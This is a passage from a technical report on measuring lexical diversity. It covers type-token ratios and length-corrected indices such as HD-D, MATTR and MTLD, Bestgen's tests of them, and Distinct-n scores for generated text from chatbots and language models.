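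They also want clinicians to use the same prompts with every child, which contradicts common advice to follow a child's interests so that the child talks more. A bored three-year-old may not produce even 50 words, but if a measure varies with the toys, norms for it require giving every child the same toys.

Clinicians have been slow to follow the advice. A 2020 survey that Yang and colleagues cite found that the TTR and mean length of utterance were the two measures speech-language pathologists most often derived from recordings. The TTR can be calculated by hand, while vocd needs a computer and at least 50 words.

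A recent study of adults, *Establishing Norm of Connected Speech Measures for Descriptive Discourses in Cantonese‐Speaking Adults* (2025), chose the TTR over vocd because many of its samples had fewer than 50 tokens. Vocd is unstable on so little text, but the TTR is also unreliable there and returns a number without any warning. *Analysis of Presurgical Language in Children with Posterior Fossa Tumours* (2026), on children with tumours at the back of the brain, computes the ratio on nouns and verbs and treats scores closer to 1 as better performance. Counting only nouns and verbs removes most function words, which are one source of distortion. The length effect remains, since a child who says only three nouns, all different, gets a perfect score for nouns. The total also includes words repeated while hesitating, so hesitation lowers the score.

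### What child-language research did not contribute

Papers on language models often trace their measures to child-language research. Guo and colleagues write that Unique-n was originally used there, and cite Johnson, Templin and Jon Miller. This conflates the history of the type-token ratio (TTR) with that of its n-gram version. The ratio began in Iowa, mostly in studies of adults, and was over a decade old when Templin applied it to young children's speech. Templin, Richards and the Hess studies all counted single words. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* is more accurate because it links only the TTR to child-language research and credits the n-gram version, Distinct-n, to the work on conversational agents by Li and colleagues.

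Researchers have since counted n-grams in transcripts of conversations with children, but mostly in what adults say to them. *Order matters* (2018) arranged the CHILDES transcripts by the child's age and counted new runs of up to six words in the speech that children heard. Speech to the youngest children contained far fewer different six-word runs, and the gap lasted almost halfway through the age-ordered transcripts. *Baby Scale* (2026) trains language models on the speech that individual children hear and describes that speech partly by its n-gram repetition rate. Li and colleagues introduced Distinct-n before both studies, so neither could be its source.

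Research on speech addressed to children has also used equal token counts. *Age-Dependent Analysis and Stochastic Generation of Child-Directed Speech* (2024) compares real transcripts with synthetic ones from a language model. It computes the TTR on random samples of 10,000 words each, far more than any single child in Templin's study produced.

The mistaken origin matters because it comes with an interpretation. Guo and colleagues and *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* both cite Jon Miller for the idea that a low score indicates limited language. Miller's reading relied on Templin's steady ratio. Richards showed that the ratio was steady because two changes had cancelled out, so a low score need not mean a small vocabulary.

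## Corrections for text length in linguistics, and a test of them

Using the same number of tokens from every child or text, as Richards recommended, removes the length effect but discards data. The shortest sample sets the size for all the others, so a researcher comparing a 240-word essay with an 890-word one has to ignore nearly three quarters of the longer one. Linguists have therefore looked for scores that use all of each text and can still be compared across lengths. Some rescale the type count with a formula meant to cancel the effect of length. Others estimate how many different words a fixed-size piece of the text would contain.

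### Rescaled ratios

Research on language learning mostly uses three formulas, which Guiraud published in 1954, Herdan in 1964 and Maas in 1972. With V for the number of types and N for the number of tokens, they are

Guiraud's R = V ÷ √N

Herdan's C = log V ÷ log N

Maas's a = √(log N − log V) ÷ log N

R and C go up with diversity. Maas's a goes down, and it is 0 for a text in which no word recurs.

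Each formula's score stays constant as a text gets longer only if vocabulary grows along a particular curve. R is constant if V grows with the square root of N, which is the Herdan-Heaps law with an exponent of 0.5. C is constant if the K in that law equals 1. Mann's writers had exponents of about 0.75 and a K of about 2, so neither R nor C would be constant for them. Maas's formula allows the growth curve to bend on logarithmic axes. With natural logarithms, its curve is the one Fontanelli and Li fitted to their books, with c fixed at 0, α at 1, and β at −a².

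Mann's group averages show how far each formula drifts between 100 and 2,800 words:

| | Patients, 100 words | Patients, 2,800 words | Freshmen, 100 words | Freshmen, 2,800 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 6.56 | 14.82 | 7.14 | 17.41 |
| C | 0.908 | 0.840 | 0.927 | 0.860 |
| a (base 10) | 0.214 | 0.216 | 0.191 | 0.202 |

R more than doubles between the 100-word segments and the full stories, so the patients' full stories score twice as high as the freshmen's segments. C has the opposite problem, and the freshmen's full stories score below the patients' segments. Maas's a ranks the freshmen ahead in every comparison, although their score changes with text length by nearly half as much as the two groups differ at 100 words.

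Zechner (2023), in *Length Dependence of Vocabulary Richness*, tested the same formulas on Swedish text collections of up to 500 million words. He cut each collection into pieces of 10 words, then 20, 50, 100 and so on, and averaged the number of types per piece. A score that changes with text length can still be useful if the curves for different collections stay apart, so Zechner checked whether the lowest point on one curve was above the highest point on another. By that standard, C was better than the plain ratio but its curves still overlapped, R was no better than C, and *a* was only marginally better.

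Since the TTR falls with length and R rises, Zechner also tried a formula in between, V ÷ N^0.75, and got much flatter curves. It works well on Mann's data too, where the freshmen score 2.26 at 100 words and 2.39 at 2,800, and the patients score 2.07 and 2.04. But 0.75 is close to the exponent of vocabulary growth for texts of that size. That exponent falls as a text gets longer, as it did in *War and Peace*, so no fixed power can keep the score constant at every length.

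Maas scores also depend on the program that computes them. Bestgen (2024), in *Measuring Lexical Diversity in Texts*, ran several programs on the first 165 words of *Alice in Wonderland*, which contain exactly 100 types. TAALED, a free program for measuring lexical diversity, gave a Maas score of 0.0442, and koRpus, a free package for the programming language R, gave 0.1386. Bestgen attributes the difference to TAALED reporting a², but that explains only part of it, because the square root of 0.0442 is 0.210. The rest comes from the base of the logarithms, since the formula for a gives 0.1386 with natural logarithms and 0.210 with base 10. Comparing Maas scores across papers therefore requires knowing both the version (a or a²) and the base.

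### Drawing words at random: vocd and HD-D

Richards, after criticising the ratio in child-language research, went on to develop vocd with David Malvern and other colleagues. The program, which they describe in *Lexical Diversity and Language Development* (2004), works as follows:

1. It draws 35 tokens at random from the text, without putting any back, and computes their TTR. It does this 100 times and averages the results.
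2. It repeats the first step with samples of 36 tokens, then 37, and so on up to 50. The outcome is a short stretch of falling curve, with one average TTR for each of 16 sample sizes.
3. It finds the value of D that brings the following formula closest to those 16 points, where n is the sample size:

   TTR = (D ÷ n) × [√(1 + 2n ÷ D) − 1]

4. Because the draws are random, it runs the whole procedure three times and reports the average D.

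A higher D means that the curve falls more slowly, so the text is more varied. Samples of 42 tokens from the *Alice* excerpt have an average TTR of 0.83, which gives a D of about 84. The program needs at least 50 tokens because its largest samples contain that many.

McCarthy and Jarvis showed in 2007 that the random draws are unnecessary. Anyone who knows how often each word occurs can calculate the average over every possible sample exactly. Suppose a text has N tokens and the type i occurs fᵢ times in it. Write "choose(N, n)" for the number of ways to pick n tokens out of N. The number of samples that miss type i altogether is choose(N − fᵢ, n), so

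expected types in n tokens = Σ [1 − choose(N − fᵢ, n) ÷ choose(N, n)]

where the sum runs over all the types. Dividing by n gives HD-D, which is the expected TTR of a random sample of n tokens. The name refers to the hypergeometric distribution, the branch of probability that covers drawing without replacement. McCarthy and Jarvis suggested n = 42, near the middle of vocd's range of 35 to 50. HD-D and vocd scores usually correlate at well above 0.90.

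The ferry passage from the start of this report has 20 tokens, so a random sample of 10 has a 50% chance of including any given word that occurs once. The nine such words contribute 4.5 expected types. The chance is 76% for each word that occurs twice (*at*, *and*), 89% for *ferry*, which occurs three times, and 96% for *the*, which occurs four times. The expected total is 7.88 types, and dividing by 10 gives an HD-D of 0.788, compared with a TTR of 0.65 for the whole passage. This HD-D would be comparable with that of a 200-word story, also calculated at n = 10.

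The idea is much older than the name. *Estimating Lexical Diversity Using the Moving Average Type-Token Ratio (MATTR)* (Bestgen, 2025) traces it to Charles Muller, who in 1964 worked out how many different words each of several texts would contain if all of them were as short as the shortest. Muller used the binomial distribution, which gives a very close approximation. Ecologists reached the same formula independently while counting species. *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity* (Hurlbert, 1971) gives the expected number of species in a random sample of n animals, which becomes the formula above if species are replaced with types and animals with tokens.

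Hurlbert uses the example of an intruder among animals to explain the difference between sampling with and without replacement. An intruder that eats every animal it meets can't meet the same one twice, so it samples without replacement. One that eats nothing samples with replacement. It may meet the same animal again, so on average it meets fewer species in the same number of encounters. For 10 draws from the ferry passage, the expected number of types is 6.61 with replacement and 7.88 without, because draws with replacement can pick the same token again.

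### Reading along the text: MATTR and MTLD

HD-D and vocd do not depend on word order. Bestgen calls them global indices, because a repeated word counts however far it is from its first occurrence. Local indices are computed only from runs of consecutive words. If the conclusion of an essay repeats its introduction almost word for word, a global index will fall, but a local one may not change.

Mann's mean segmental TTR is the oldest local index. Users today typically cut the text into segments of 50 tokens instead of 100. Words left over after the last full segment don't count, so a 240-word essay loses its final 40 words.

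MATTR, the moving-average TTR that Yang and colleagues tried on children's speech, avoids this by using overlapping segments. With a window of 50 tokens, the calculation starts with the TTR of words 1 to 50, then takes words 2 to 51, then 3 to 52, and continues to the end of the text. The score is the mean of all these ratios:

MATTR = (V₁ + V₂ + … ) ÷ [n × (N − n + 1)]

where n is the window size, V₁ is the number of types in the first window, and so on through all N − n + 1 windows. The 165-word *Alice* excerpt has 116 windows of 50 words, and its MATTR is 0.799.

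Language-learning research usually computes MATTR with a window of 50 tokens, while koRpus' *MATTR* function uses 100 by default. *MATTR User Manual* (Covington, 2007), which accompanied the first program for this measure, recommends a window of 100 words or less for finding repetition. For measuring the size of a writer's vocabulary, it recommends a large window, up to the full length of the shortest text.

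MATTR gives less weight to words near either end of a text because they fall into fewer windows, a flaw that users seldom notice. In a 200-word text with a 50-word window, the first word appears in one window, the second word in two, and only words 50 to 151 appear in the full 50. Bestgen demonstrates the effect with a five-word text in which one word occurs once and another four times, using a window of three. If the word that occurs once comes first, the three windows contain 2, 1 and 1 types, and MATTR is 0.44. If it is in the middle, every window contains 2 types and MATTR is 0.67. Both versions have a TTR of 0.4.

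The same result holds at a more realistic length, in an artificial text of 200 words where 48 words occur once and another word fills the remaining 152 places. MATTR is 0.176 when the 48 words are together at one end, about 0.10 when half are at each end, and 0.338 when they are together in the middle. No real writer produces such a text, so Bestgen checked where words that occur only once appear in 180 texts by learners of Italian. These words were more common near the ends in some texts and in the middle in others, and he found the same in texts by learners of Czech, English and German. The bias can therefore affect real texts, though its typical size is still unclear. He recommends MATTR for tracking how diversity rises and falls through a long text, and HD-D for a single overall score.

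The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is the average number of words a text runs before its TTR falls below a fixed value, normally 0.72. The program starts with the first ten words and adds one word at a time. When the TTR drops below 0.72, it closes the segment and starts again with the next ten words. The text nearly always ends partway through a segment, which the program counts as a fraction of a full one. It then repeats the process from the last word backwards, because the two directions break the text in different places, and averages the two results.

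In the *Alice* excerpt, the ratio first drops below 0.72 at word 56, the *or* in "without pictures or conversations". The next segment lasts 95 words. The last 14 words contain 13 types, a ratio of 0.929, which is about a quarter of the way from 1 down to 0.72. The excerpt therefore contains 2.255 segments, with an average length of 165 ÷ 2.255 = 73.2 words. Going backwards, the segments last 103 and 49 words, and the remaining 13 words contain no repeats, so they count as zero and the average is 165 ÷ 2 = 82.5 words. The MTLD is the average of the two results, 77.8 words.

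The nine-word gap between the two directions shows how much a short text's score depends on where the breaks fall and how the leftover words are counted. This dependence is strongest for the most diverse texts, because they have the fewest segments. In 2020, Vidal and Jarvis proposed MTLD-W, a version that reduces the effect of the last segment.

| Index | View of the text | Size or threshold | *Alice* excerpt |
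|---|---|---|---|
| TTR | global | whole text | 0.606 |
| Guiraud's R | global | whole text | 7.79 |
| Herdan's C | global | whole text | 0.902 |
| HD-D | global | 42 tokens | 0.828 |
| Mean segmental TTR | local | 50 tokens | 0.813 |
| MATTR | local | 50 tokens | 0.799 |
| MTLD | local | TTR of 0.72 | 77.8 words |

### Bestgen's test

Researchers have tested these indices many times and reached contradictory conclusions. Bestgen blames much of the disagreement on method, and his review tests the methods as well as the indices. He used 188 argumentative essays of 240 to 400 tokens by learners of English from Asia, and another 223, of 485 to 890 tokens, by French, German and Spanish speakers. He cut each essay in the first set to 240 tokens and each in the second to 400, then made versions a half, a third and a quarter of that length. An index that corrects for length should give all four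 versions of an essay the same score.

There are several ways to shorten an essay, and each changes something besides length. Bestgen used four:

- Parallel sampling cuts the essay into consecutive halves, thirds or quarters and averages their scores. It is the most common method. Its flaw is that a word in the introduction and its repeat in the conclusion end up in different pieces, so a global index loses repeats that it had counted in the full essay.
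- Random sampling shuffles all the words and takes the first 120, 80 or 60 (for the shorter essays). Any word can then end up beside any other, but the result no longer reads like a text.
- Ordered random sampling draws the same words and puts them back in their original order, like an essay with random gaps.
- Alternating token sampling takes each successive group of two, three or four words and sends one word at random to each sample. The samples keep the original order and cover the whole essay evenly.

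For the three methods with a random step, he repeated the draw 10,000 times and averaged the scores.

He also changed the statistics. Most earlier studies used an analysis of variance to compare the average scores at each length, and counted an index as safe if the averages did not differ significantly. This test can miss unstable scores and reject stable ones, as it did for MATTR on the shorter essays. With parallel sampling, the averages hardly differed (p = 0.67), but the scores of many individual essays changed considerably, and so did their ranking. With random sampling, every essay kept almost the same score at each length, so a shift of only 0.0001 in the average was statistically significant (p = 0.03).

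Bestgen used the intraclass correlation coefficient instead, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between essays. It equals 1 if each essay gets the same score at every length, and it drops if length shifts the scores, whether by the same amount for every essay or by different amounts.

Five of the ten indices did extremely poorly, namely the TTR, R, C, a, and an index that averages ten random samples of 50 words drawn with replacement. The other five did much better, with coefficients almost always above 0.90. They were HD-D, MATTR, MTLD, the mean segmental TTR, and an average over ten runs of 50 consecutive words with random starting points. HD-D was nearly perfect, at 0.9993 or higher in six of the eight combinations of essays and sampling method. The two exceptions came from parallel sampling, which penalises global indices. MATTR did only negligibly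 better than MTLD. A third set of texts, in which learners of English retold a clip from Charlie Chaplin's film *The Kid*, led to the same conclusions.

Sampling with replacement doesn't remove the effect of text length, even though the index uses samples of 50 words for every text, because 50 draws from a short text often pick the same token twice. From a 240-word essay, 50 draws pick about 45 different tokens on average. From a 60-word version of the same essay, they pick about 34. Even a text that never repeated a word would score about 0.90 at 240 words and 0.68 at 60. HD-D avoids this problem because it never draws the same token twice within a sample.

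HD-D's near-perfect result was partly to be expected, as Bestgen acknowledges, because random sampling without replacement is the process that the HD-D formula averages over. Alternating token sampling is little harder for HD-D, which ignores word order, because it also draws words at random without replacement, only spread more evenly over the essay. Both methods compare an essay with samples of its own words, and none of the four methods compares real texts of different lengths. Bestgen suggests asking learners to write several complete essays of different lengths on the same topic. The results might well be less tidy, since a writer with more room may bring in new subjects.

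McCarthy and Jarvis had themselves concluded that HD-D depends on length. They calculated it for the first 50 words of 141 texts, then the first 51, and so on up to 200, and found that the typical score fell slightly and then rose slowly. Bestgen repeated the analysis on his 188 shorter essays and got the same average curve. But the curves for some essays rose and those for others fell, some of them steadily. He argues that if length itself raised HD-D, every curve should rise. The more likely explanation is that some writers vary their words more as they go on and others less, which a good measure should detect.

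### When sample size reverses a ranking

Even an index that is unaffected by text length has a parameter that sets a length. HD-D needs a sample size, MATTR a window size, and MTLD a threshold that determines how long its segments are. Bestgen calls this the second length problem, and unlike the first, it has no solution.

Take two invented texts of 100 words. Text A uses one word 51 times and 49 other words once each. Text B uses 25 words four times each. Text A has twice as many types, 50 against 25, but half of it is a single word. The HD-D formula gives the number of different words to expect in a random sample of each:

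| Sample size | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.74 | 1.97 |
| 10 | 5.9 | 8.7 |
| 42 | 21.6 | 22.3 |
| 50 | 25.5 | 23.5 |
| 100 (whole text) | 50 | 25 |

In a sample of 10 words from text A, about five are the same word, so B looks much more varied. A sample of 50 contains, on average, 23.5 of text B's 25 distinct words but only half of A's rare words, so a longer sample can add few new words from B and many from A. The curves cross between 44 and 45 words. B is therefore more diverse at HD-D's conventional 42 words, and A is more diverse at the 50 words that many other indices use. Both results are correct, and correcting for length cannot determine which text is more diverse.

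The crossover happens because common and rare words enter a sample at different rates. In a text of 300 words, a random sample of 50 has a 98% chance of containing a word that occurs 20 times, but only a 17% chance of containing a word that occurs once. Enlarging the sample to 200 words raises the chance for the rare word to 67%, but can hardly raise it for the common word. Small samples therefore mostly reflect how evenly a text uses its common words, and large ones reflect how many rare words it has.

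The same mechanism explains why adding a second occurrence of a rare word can raise HD-D, as McCarthy and Jarvis noticed. If a word that occurs once in text A is repeated at the end, the TTR falls from 0.500 to 0.495, but the expected number of types in a sample of 42 tokens rises from 21.58 to 21.62, because the sample is now much more likely to include that word.

Hurlbert warned ecologists about the same reversal in 1971. One collection of animals may contain more species than another in small samples but fewer in large ones, so a comparison at a single sample size permits "only limited conclusions". He recommended plotting the whole curve of species against sample size. He also noted that the statistician Udny Yule had encountered the problem in 1944 while comparing authors' vocabularies. Yule concluded that an author who uses twice as many different words as another in samples of a given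 size need not have twice the vocabulary overall.

The Swedish collections show that this also happens in real text. In samples of 100 words, Zechner found that all the novels scored below most of the social media text. In samples of 10,000 words, two of the four collections of novels scored above every blog and forum collection. Newspapers did best at around 10,000 words, perhaps because they mention many names but return to the same topics. The curves crossed often enough for Zechner to conclude that no single number can rank the collections. Studies of language models that draw 40,000 n-grams from each model also measure only one point on such a curve.

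Bestgen tested how much the setting matters by recomputing each index on his essays with ten settings. The sample or window ranged from 24 to 240 tokens for the shorter essays and from 40 to 400 for the longer ones, and the MTLD threshold ranged from 0.66 to 0.75. Since changing the setting was bound to change the scores, this time he checked only whether the essays kept the same order. The highest coefficients for this agreement were barely above 0.90. HD-D was the least affected overall, followed by MATTR and MTLD, but with every index the ranking of some essays changed with the setting.

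He then asked whether the setting would change the outcome of a typical study. Researchers often correlate diversity scores with the grades that raters give to essays, and he computed this correlation at each setting. The table gives the lowest and highest values:

| | Shorter essays | Longer essays |
|---|---|---|
| HD-D | 0.285–0.342 | 0.480–0.515 |
| MATTR | 0.341–0.390 | 0.445–0.474 |
| MTLD | 0.242–0.320 | 0.436–0.461 |

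Most of these differences could be chance. Across five indices and the two sets of essays, the gap between the highest and lowest correlation was statistically significant only for MTLD on the shorter essays and for the index with ten random runs of 50 words on the longer ones. No gap was significant for the Chaplin retellings. The best setting also varied. On the shorter essays, the correlation for HD-D mostly rose with sample size, and the correlation for MATTR fell with window size.

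This is reassuring for studies of trends across hundreds of texts, because some essays move up while others move down and the trend remains. It is much less reassuring for a comparison of two texts or two authors, where a single crossing is enough to reverse the finding.

### Choosing an index and a sample size

Bestgen advises against every index that doesn't reduce texts to a common length, and singles out Guiraud's R because language-learning studies still use it widely. The risk is greatest when text length is related to what a study is about, as it is for language learners and children with language impairments. Better writers tend to write more, so an index that rises with length will correlate with quality even if it doesn't measure vocabulary.

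For an overall score, Bestgen recommends HD-D and offers three ways to choose the sample size. A cautious researcher can calculate HD-D at several sizes and check that the conclusions hold at all of them, which would have revealed that the scores of texts A and B cross. A researcher who thinks rare words matter at least as much as common ones should use the length of the shortest text in the study, provided that the rare words are not spelling mistakes. The third option is to keep 42, which most texts are long enough for and which matches vocd and earlier HD-D studies. Using the shortest text's length makes it harder to compare scores between studies, but Bestgen thinks the loss is small. Raw scores also depend on the writing prompt and other details, so researchers rarely compare them directly.

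For measuring repetition over short distances, he recommends MATTR or MTLD. The MATTR window should depend on the distance of interest. A window of ten words catches the immediate repeats of a hesitant speaker, and a large one also catches a phrase repeated a page later. If a study has no reason to prefer a particular size, a window of 50 at least matches earlier work.

In 2018, Treffers-Daller and colleagues proposed a simpler method, which counts the types in one section of fixed length from the middle of each text, much as Templin had used the middle 50 utterances of a recording. They found that this count distinguished learners at different levels slightly better than other measures did. *Back to basics in measuring lexical diversity: Too simple to be true* (2024) criticizes the method. An obvious weakness is that the score depends on a single passage. A 200-word section covers only a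 quarter of an 800-word essay, and if the writer happens to be quoting or listing there, the score will not reflect the rest of the essay. HD-D with a sample size of 200 also compares texts at a fixed length of 200 words, but it uses every word of each text.

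## From words to n-grams: measuring generated text, 2016 to 2023

Linguists corrected the type-token ratio for length so they could compare writers. Researchers who built chatbots adopted the ratio in the mid-2010s because their systems gave the same dull reply to almost anything a person typed.

### Dull replies and Distinct-n

These chatbots were sequence-to-sequence models, neural networks that read a message and produce a reply one word at a time. Developers trained them to give high probability to the replies people had written. Li and colleagues, in a 2015 paper usually cited as 2016, found that this training favored generic replies. "I don't know" fits nearly any message and appears in 0.45% of the sentences in their film-subtitle data, while any particular informative answer is rare. For the message "How old are you?", their model ranked "I don't know" first and "I'm fine" second,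 well ahead of "Twenty-five". On the subtitle data, four stock sentences made up 32% of everything the model produced.

They proposed choosing the reply with the highest value of

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

where S is the message and T the reply. The first term is the usual one, the probability of the reply given the message. The second is the probability of the reply whatever the message was, so subtracting it penalises replies that suit everything, and λ sets the size of the penalty. This criterion is called maximum mutual information (MMI), and they tried two versions. MMI-antiLM penalises only the first few words of a reply, because a penalty on the whole reply produced ungrammatical sentences. MMI-bidi draws up a long list of candidates with the ordinary model and then reranks them, using a second model that estimates how likely the message is given the reply. *Why are Sequence-to-Sequence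 Models So Dull?* (2018) points out the cost of training that reverse model.

Li and colleagues also needed a way to measure dullness. BLEU, the standard automatic score, measures how many n-grams a reply shares with replies people wrote, but it doesn't measure whether a system repeats itself from one conversation to the next. Celikyilmaz, Clark and Gao (2020), in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, list diversity among the qualities that human evaluation is poorly suited to measure, even with many judges. A judge who sees one exchange at a time can't tell that the system gave the same answer to many other people.

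*A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (2016) counted the different words in all of a system's replies, did the same for bigrams, and divided both counts by the total number of generated words. It called the results distinct-1 and distinct-2. It divided the counts to avoid favouring systems that write long sentences, but this overcorrects. New words appear less often as a text grows, so a system with longer replies tends to score lower. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022) replaced the divisor with an expected number of different words.

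The main experiment used 23 million conversation snippets from Twitter for training and 2,114 for testing. It also included two older systems, trained on about 50 million examples, that treat replying as a kind of translation from message to response.

| System | BLEU | distinct-1 | distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence-to-sequence, baseline | 4.31 | 0.023 | 0.107 |
| Sequence-to-sequence, greedy search | 4.51 | 0.032 | 0.148 |
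| MMI-antiLM | 4.86 | 0.033 | 0.175 |
| MMI-bidi | 5.22 | 0.051 | 0.270 |
| Translation | 3.60 | 0.098 | 0.351 |
| Translation, neural reranking | 4.44 | 0.101 | 0.358 |

The unigram scores look tiny because they are pooled over the whole test set. If replies averaged eight words, the baseline used about 390 different words in some 17,000, and MMI-bidi used about 860. On the subtitle data, MMI-antiLM raised distinct-1 from 0.0056 to 0.0184 and distinct-2 from 0.0136 to 0.066. The paper gives the baseline's distinct-1 on Twitter as 0.023 in the table but 0.017 in the discussion of the subtitle results, though the improvement is large enough that the discrepancy hardly matters.

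In the human evaluation, five judges compared each pair of replies for 1,000 test messages and were told to prefer the more specific one. They preferred MMI-bidi to the baseline by an average margin of 0.11 and to greedy search by 0.08. The largest margin, 0.29, was over the translation system, even though that system had nearly twice the distinct-1 score. More diversity went with better replies among the neural models, but not when they were compared with the translation system. So from its first use on chatbots, Distinct-n could detect one known failure but was a poor guide to which system was best.

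### What each size of n-gram registers

Unigram scores reflect vocabulary, but in a large pool they also reflect grammar, because words like *the* and *you* keep recurring. They can still reveal a narrow vocabulary. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, had groups of language-model agents discuss a topic and write a research proposal together, then compared the proposals' titles after removing the most common words. Groups of simulated experts from different fields produced 729 different words in 10,411 tokens, a TTR of 0.070. Groups of simulated junior researchers produced 958 in 6,146, a TTR of 0.156. Part of this gap comes from the difference in sample size, but the experts' vocabulary was still narrower, because their larger sample contained fewer different words.

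Bigrams and trigrams capture repeated phrasing. Many repeated bigrams come from grammar (*of the*, *in a*), while a repeated trigram is more often a phrase the writer or model could have varied. If a model often opens with "It is important", its unigram score falls only a little, since *it*, *is* and perhaps *important* would have recurred anyway, but each repeat adds a duplicate trigram and lowers the trigram score.

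Longer runs are nearly all unique, so they separate models less. The two harbour sentences from earlier in this report ("The harbour was quiet that morning" and "The harbour was busy that evening") are close to being the same sentence, and together they have a Distinct-4 of 1, because the one word changed in the middle breaks every four-word run. Chen and colleagues give this as their reason for using trigrams, and they checked the choice by recomputing their score with bigrams and 4-grams. Their version of Distinct-n leaves out common words and gives more weight to n-grams that appear in few proposals. They scored five ways of organising the agents, with about 1,000 proposals for each:

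| Agents in the group | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers only | 0.563 | 0.788 | 0.883 |
| Senior expert leading juniors | 0.543 | 0.780 | 0.897 |
| Mixed seniority | 0.530 | 0.781 | 0.882 |
| Experts from different fields | 0.465 | 0.734 | 0.866 |
| No assigned roles | 0.426 | 0.638 | 0.754 |

Among the four kinds of group with assigned roles, the gap between the highest and lowest score shrinks from 0.098 with bigrams to 0.054 with trigrams and 0.031 with 4-grams. The groups without roles score far lower at every size, so 4-grams still detect heavy copying but barely separate the other groups. Chen and colleagues conclude that the overall pattern does not depend on n, which is fair, but the top-scoring group does. Juniors score highest with bigrams and trigrams, and the groups with a senior leader score highest with 4-grams.

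Not everyone agrees that 4-grams are too long. *Exploration-Driven Optimization for Test-Time Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) reports only a pooled Distinct-4, which it calls a balanced choice and "common practice". The right size probably depends on how repetitive the text is. In *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022), Su, Lan and colleagues had the language model GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages for 128 tokens. With greedy search, which always takes the most probable next token, the model fell into loops, and 62% of its 4-grams were duplicates, against 0.3% in the human text. Any n would reveal repetition that heavy. With nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more probable tokens, only 0.4% of the model's 4-grams were duplicates, barely different from the human text. For bigrams, the duplicate rate was 4.5% with nucleus sampling and 3.9% in the human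 text, a small gap but easier to see.

### Averaging over three sizes

Guo and colleagues average Unique-n over unigrams, bigrams and trigrams in the benchmark that popularized this form of the score, but they don't explain why. One likely reason is that in a large pool, unigram scores are near the bottom of the scale and trigram scores near the top, so any one size might miss a change that another would show. Another is that one number is much easier to plot than three for six models and five tasks.

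Averaging also penalizes some kinds of repetition more than others, whether or not anyone intended it. If a text repeats a phrase of k words that occur nowhere else, the repeat adds k duplicate unigrams, k − 1 duplicate bigrams and k − 2 duplicate trigrams. A single repeated word therefore adds 1 duplicate n-gram, a repeated pair adds 3, three repeated words in a row add 6, and ten in a row add 27. Per word, the penalty for copying a long passage is nearly three times the penalty for reusing scattered words. This seems sensible for generated text, where stock phrases are the usual complaint.

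The drawback is that very different texts can end up with the same average. Here are two invented passages of 20 words each.

> A: The baker sold a loaf to the sailor, and a boy took the crumbs to a gull near the pier.
>
> B: Rain fell softly on roofs as night came, and rain fell softly over empty streets while children slept near windows.

Passage A repeats *the* three times, *a* twice and *to* once, but no two-word sequence occurs twice. Passage B repeats only "rain fell softly". In each passage, repetition reduces the number of distinct n-grams by six.

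| | Passage A | Passage B |
|---|---|---|
| Unigrams | 14 ÷ 20 = 0.700 | 17 ÷ 20 = 0.850 |
| Bigrams | 19 ÷ 19 = 1.000 | 17 ÷ 19 = 0.895 |
| Trigrams | 18 ÷ 18 = 1.000 | 17 ÷ 18 = 0.944 |
| Average | 0.900 | 0.896 |

Both passages score 0.90 to two decimals. Most readers would notice the repetition in B but none in A, where the repeated words are ones that English grammar more or less demands. The three separate ratios show the difference, but the average hides it. The same can happen when comparing two versions of a model. If the unigram ratio falls by 0.05, the trigram ratio rises by 0.05 and the third ratio is unchanged, the average stays the same, although the newer model uses a smaller vocabulary and fewer stock phrases.

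Even when the three n-gram sizes have equal weights, the size whose scores vary most from model to model will mostly determine the ranking. In Li and colleagues' Twitter results, distinct-1 ranges from 0.023 to 0.101 and distinct-2 from 0.107 to 0.358. The bigram range is about three times as wide, so an average of the two would mostly follow the bigrams, and a reader who saw only the average couldn't tell which size influenced it most.

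The average is still a reasonable first look if the paper also reports the separate ratios, which adds three columns to a table.

### Sums, products and separate reports

Other researchers combine the sizes differently or leave them apart. Chaudhary (2025), in *Evals for Diversity in Synthetic Data*, lists papers that report each size separately, papers that add the ratios up and papers that multiply them. The sum in *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* runs over n = 1 to 4, and Su and colleagues' product over n = 2 to 4. Chaudhary also describes a product that starts from unigrams. The two passages above show what the choice can do:

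| Score | Passage A | Passage B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct-4 alone | 1.000 | 1.000 | tie |
| Average, n = 1 to 3 | 0.900 | 0.896 | A, barely |
| Sum, n = 1 to 4 | 3.700 | 3.689 | A, barely |
| Product, n = 2 to 4 | 1.000 | 0.845 | A |
| Product, n = 1 to 4 | 0.700 | 0.718 | B |

Sums and averages over the same n-gram sizes always rank texts the same way, because one is a multiple of the other. A product can rank them differently, because a single low ratio sharply lowers the whole product. The choice to include unigrams therefore matters a great deal, and here it reverses the result.

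Multiplying the ratios of unique n-grams also widens the gap between repetitive and varied text more than averaging them does. Su and colleagues' human continuations repeat 3.92% of their bigrams, 0.88% of their trigrams and 0.28% of their 4-grams, so the product is 0.961 × 0.991 × 0.997 = 0.95. For GPT-2 with greedy search, the three percentages are 69, 65 and 62, and the product is 0.04. The averages would be 0.98 and 0.35. The human text scores about 24 times as high by the product, but not quite three times as high by the average. The product suits Su and colleagues' purpose of flagging models that get stuck in loops, but it would also exaggerate modest differences between two good models.

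*The GEM Benchmark* (2021), a collection of text-generation tasks with a shared set of scores, reports Distinct-1 and Distinct-2 in separate columns and, on principle, does not combine its measures into a single number. Its results also show why Distinct-2 scores cannot be compared directly across datasets, even when they are reported separately and clearly labelled. The language model T5 scored 0.54 when it described data from tables and 0.72 when it simplified sentences, yet its mean segmental TTR, computed on 100-word segments as Mann did in 1944, was 0.73 for both. Dividing the benchmark's vocabulary sizes by its Distinct-1 scores suggests that T5 produced about 117,000 words for the tables and 43,000 for the simplified sentences. Much of the gap in Distinct-2 is therefore probably due to the length effect.

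Distinct or Unique scores from two papers are comparable only if both papers used the same n-gram sizes, combined them in the same way, split text into words by the same rules and counted about the same number of n-grams. Papers rarely match on all four. Comparisons within a single paper are much safer because these choices are normally the same for every model.

### One name for several ratios

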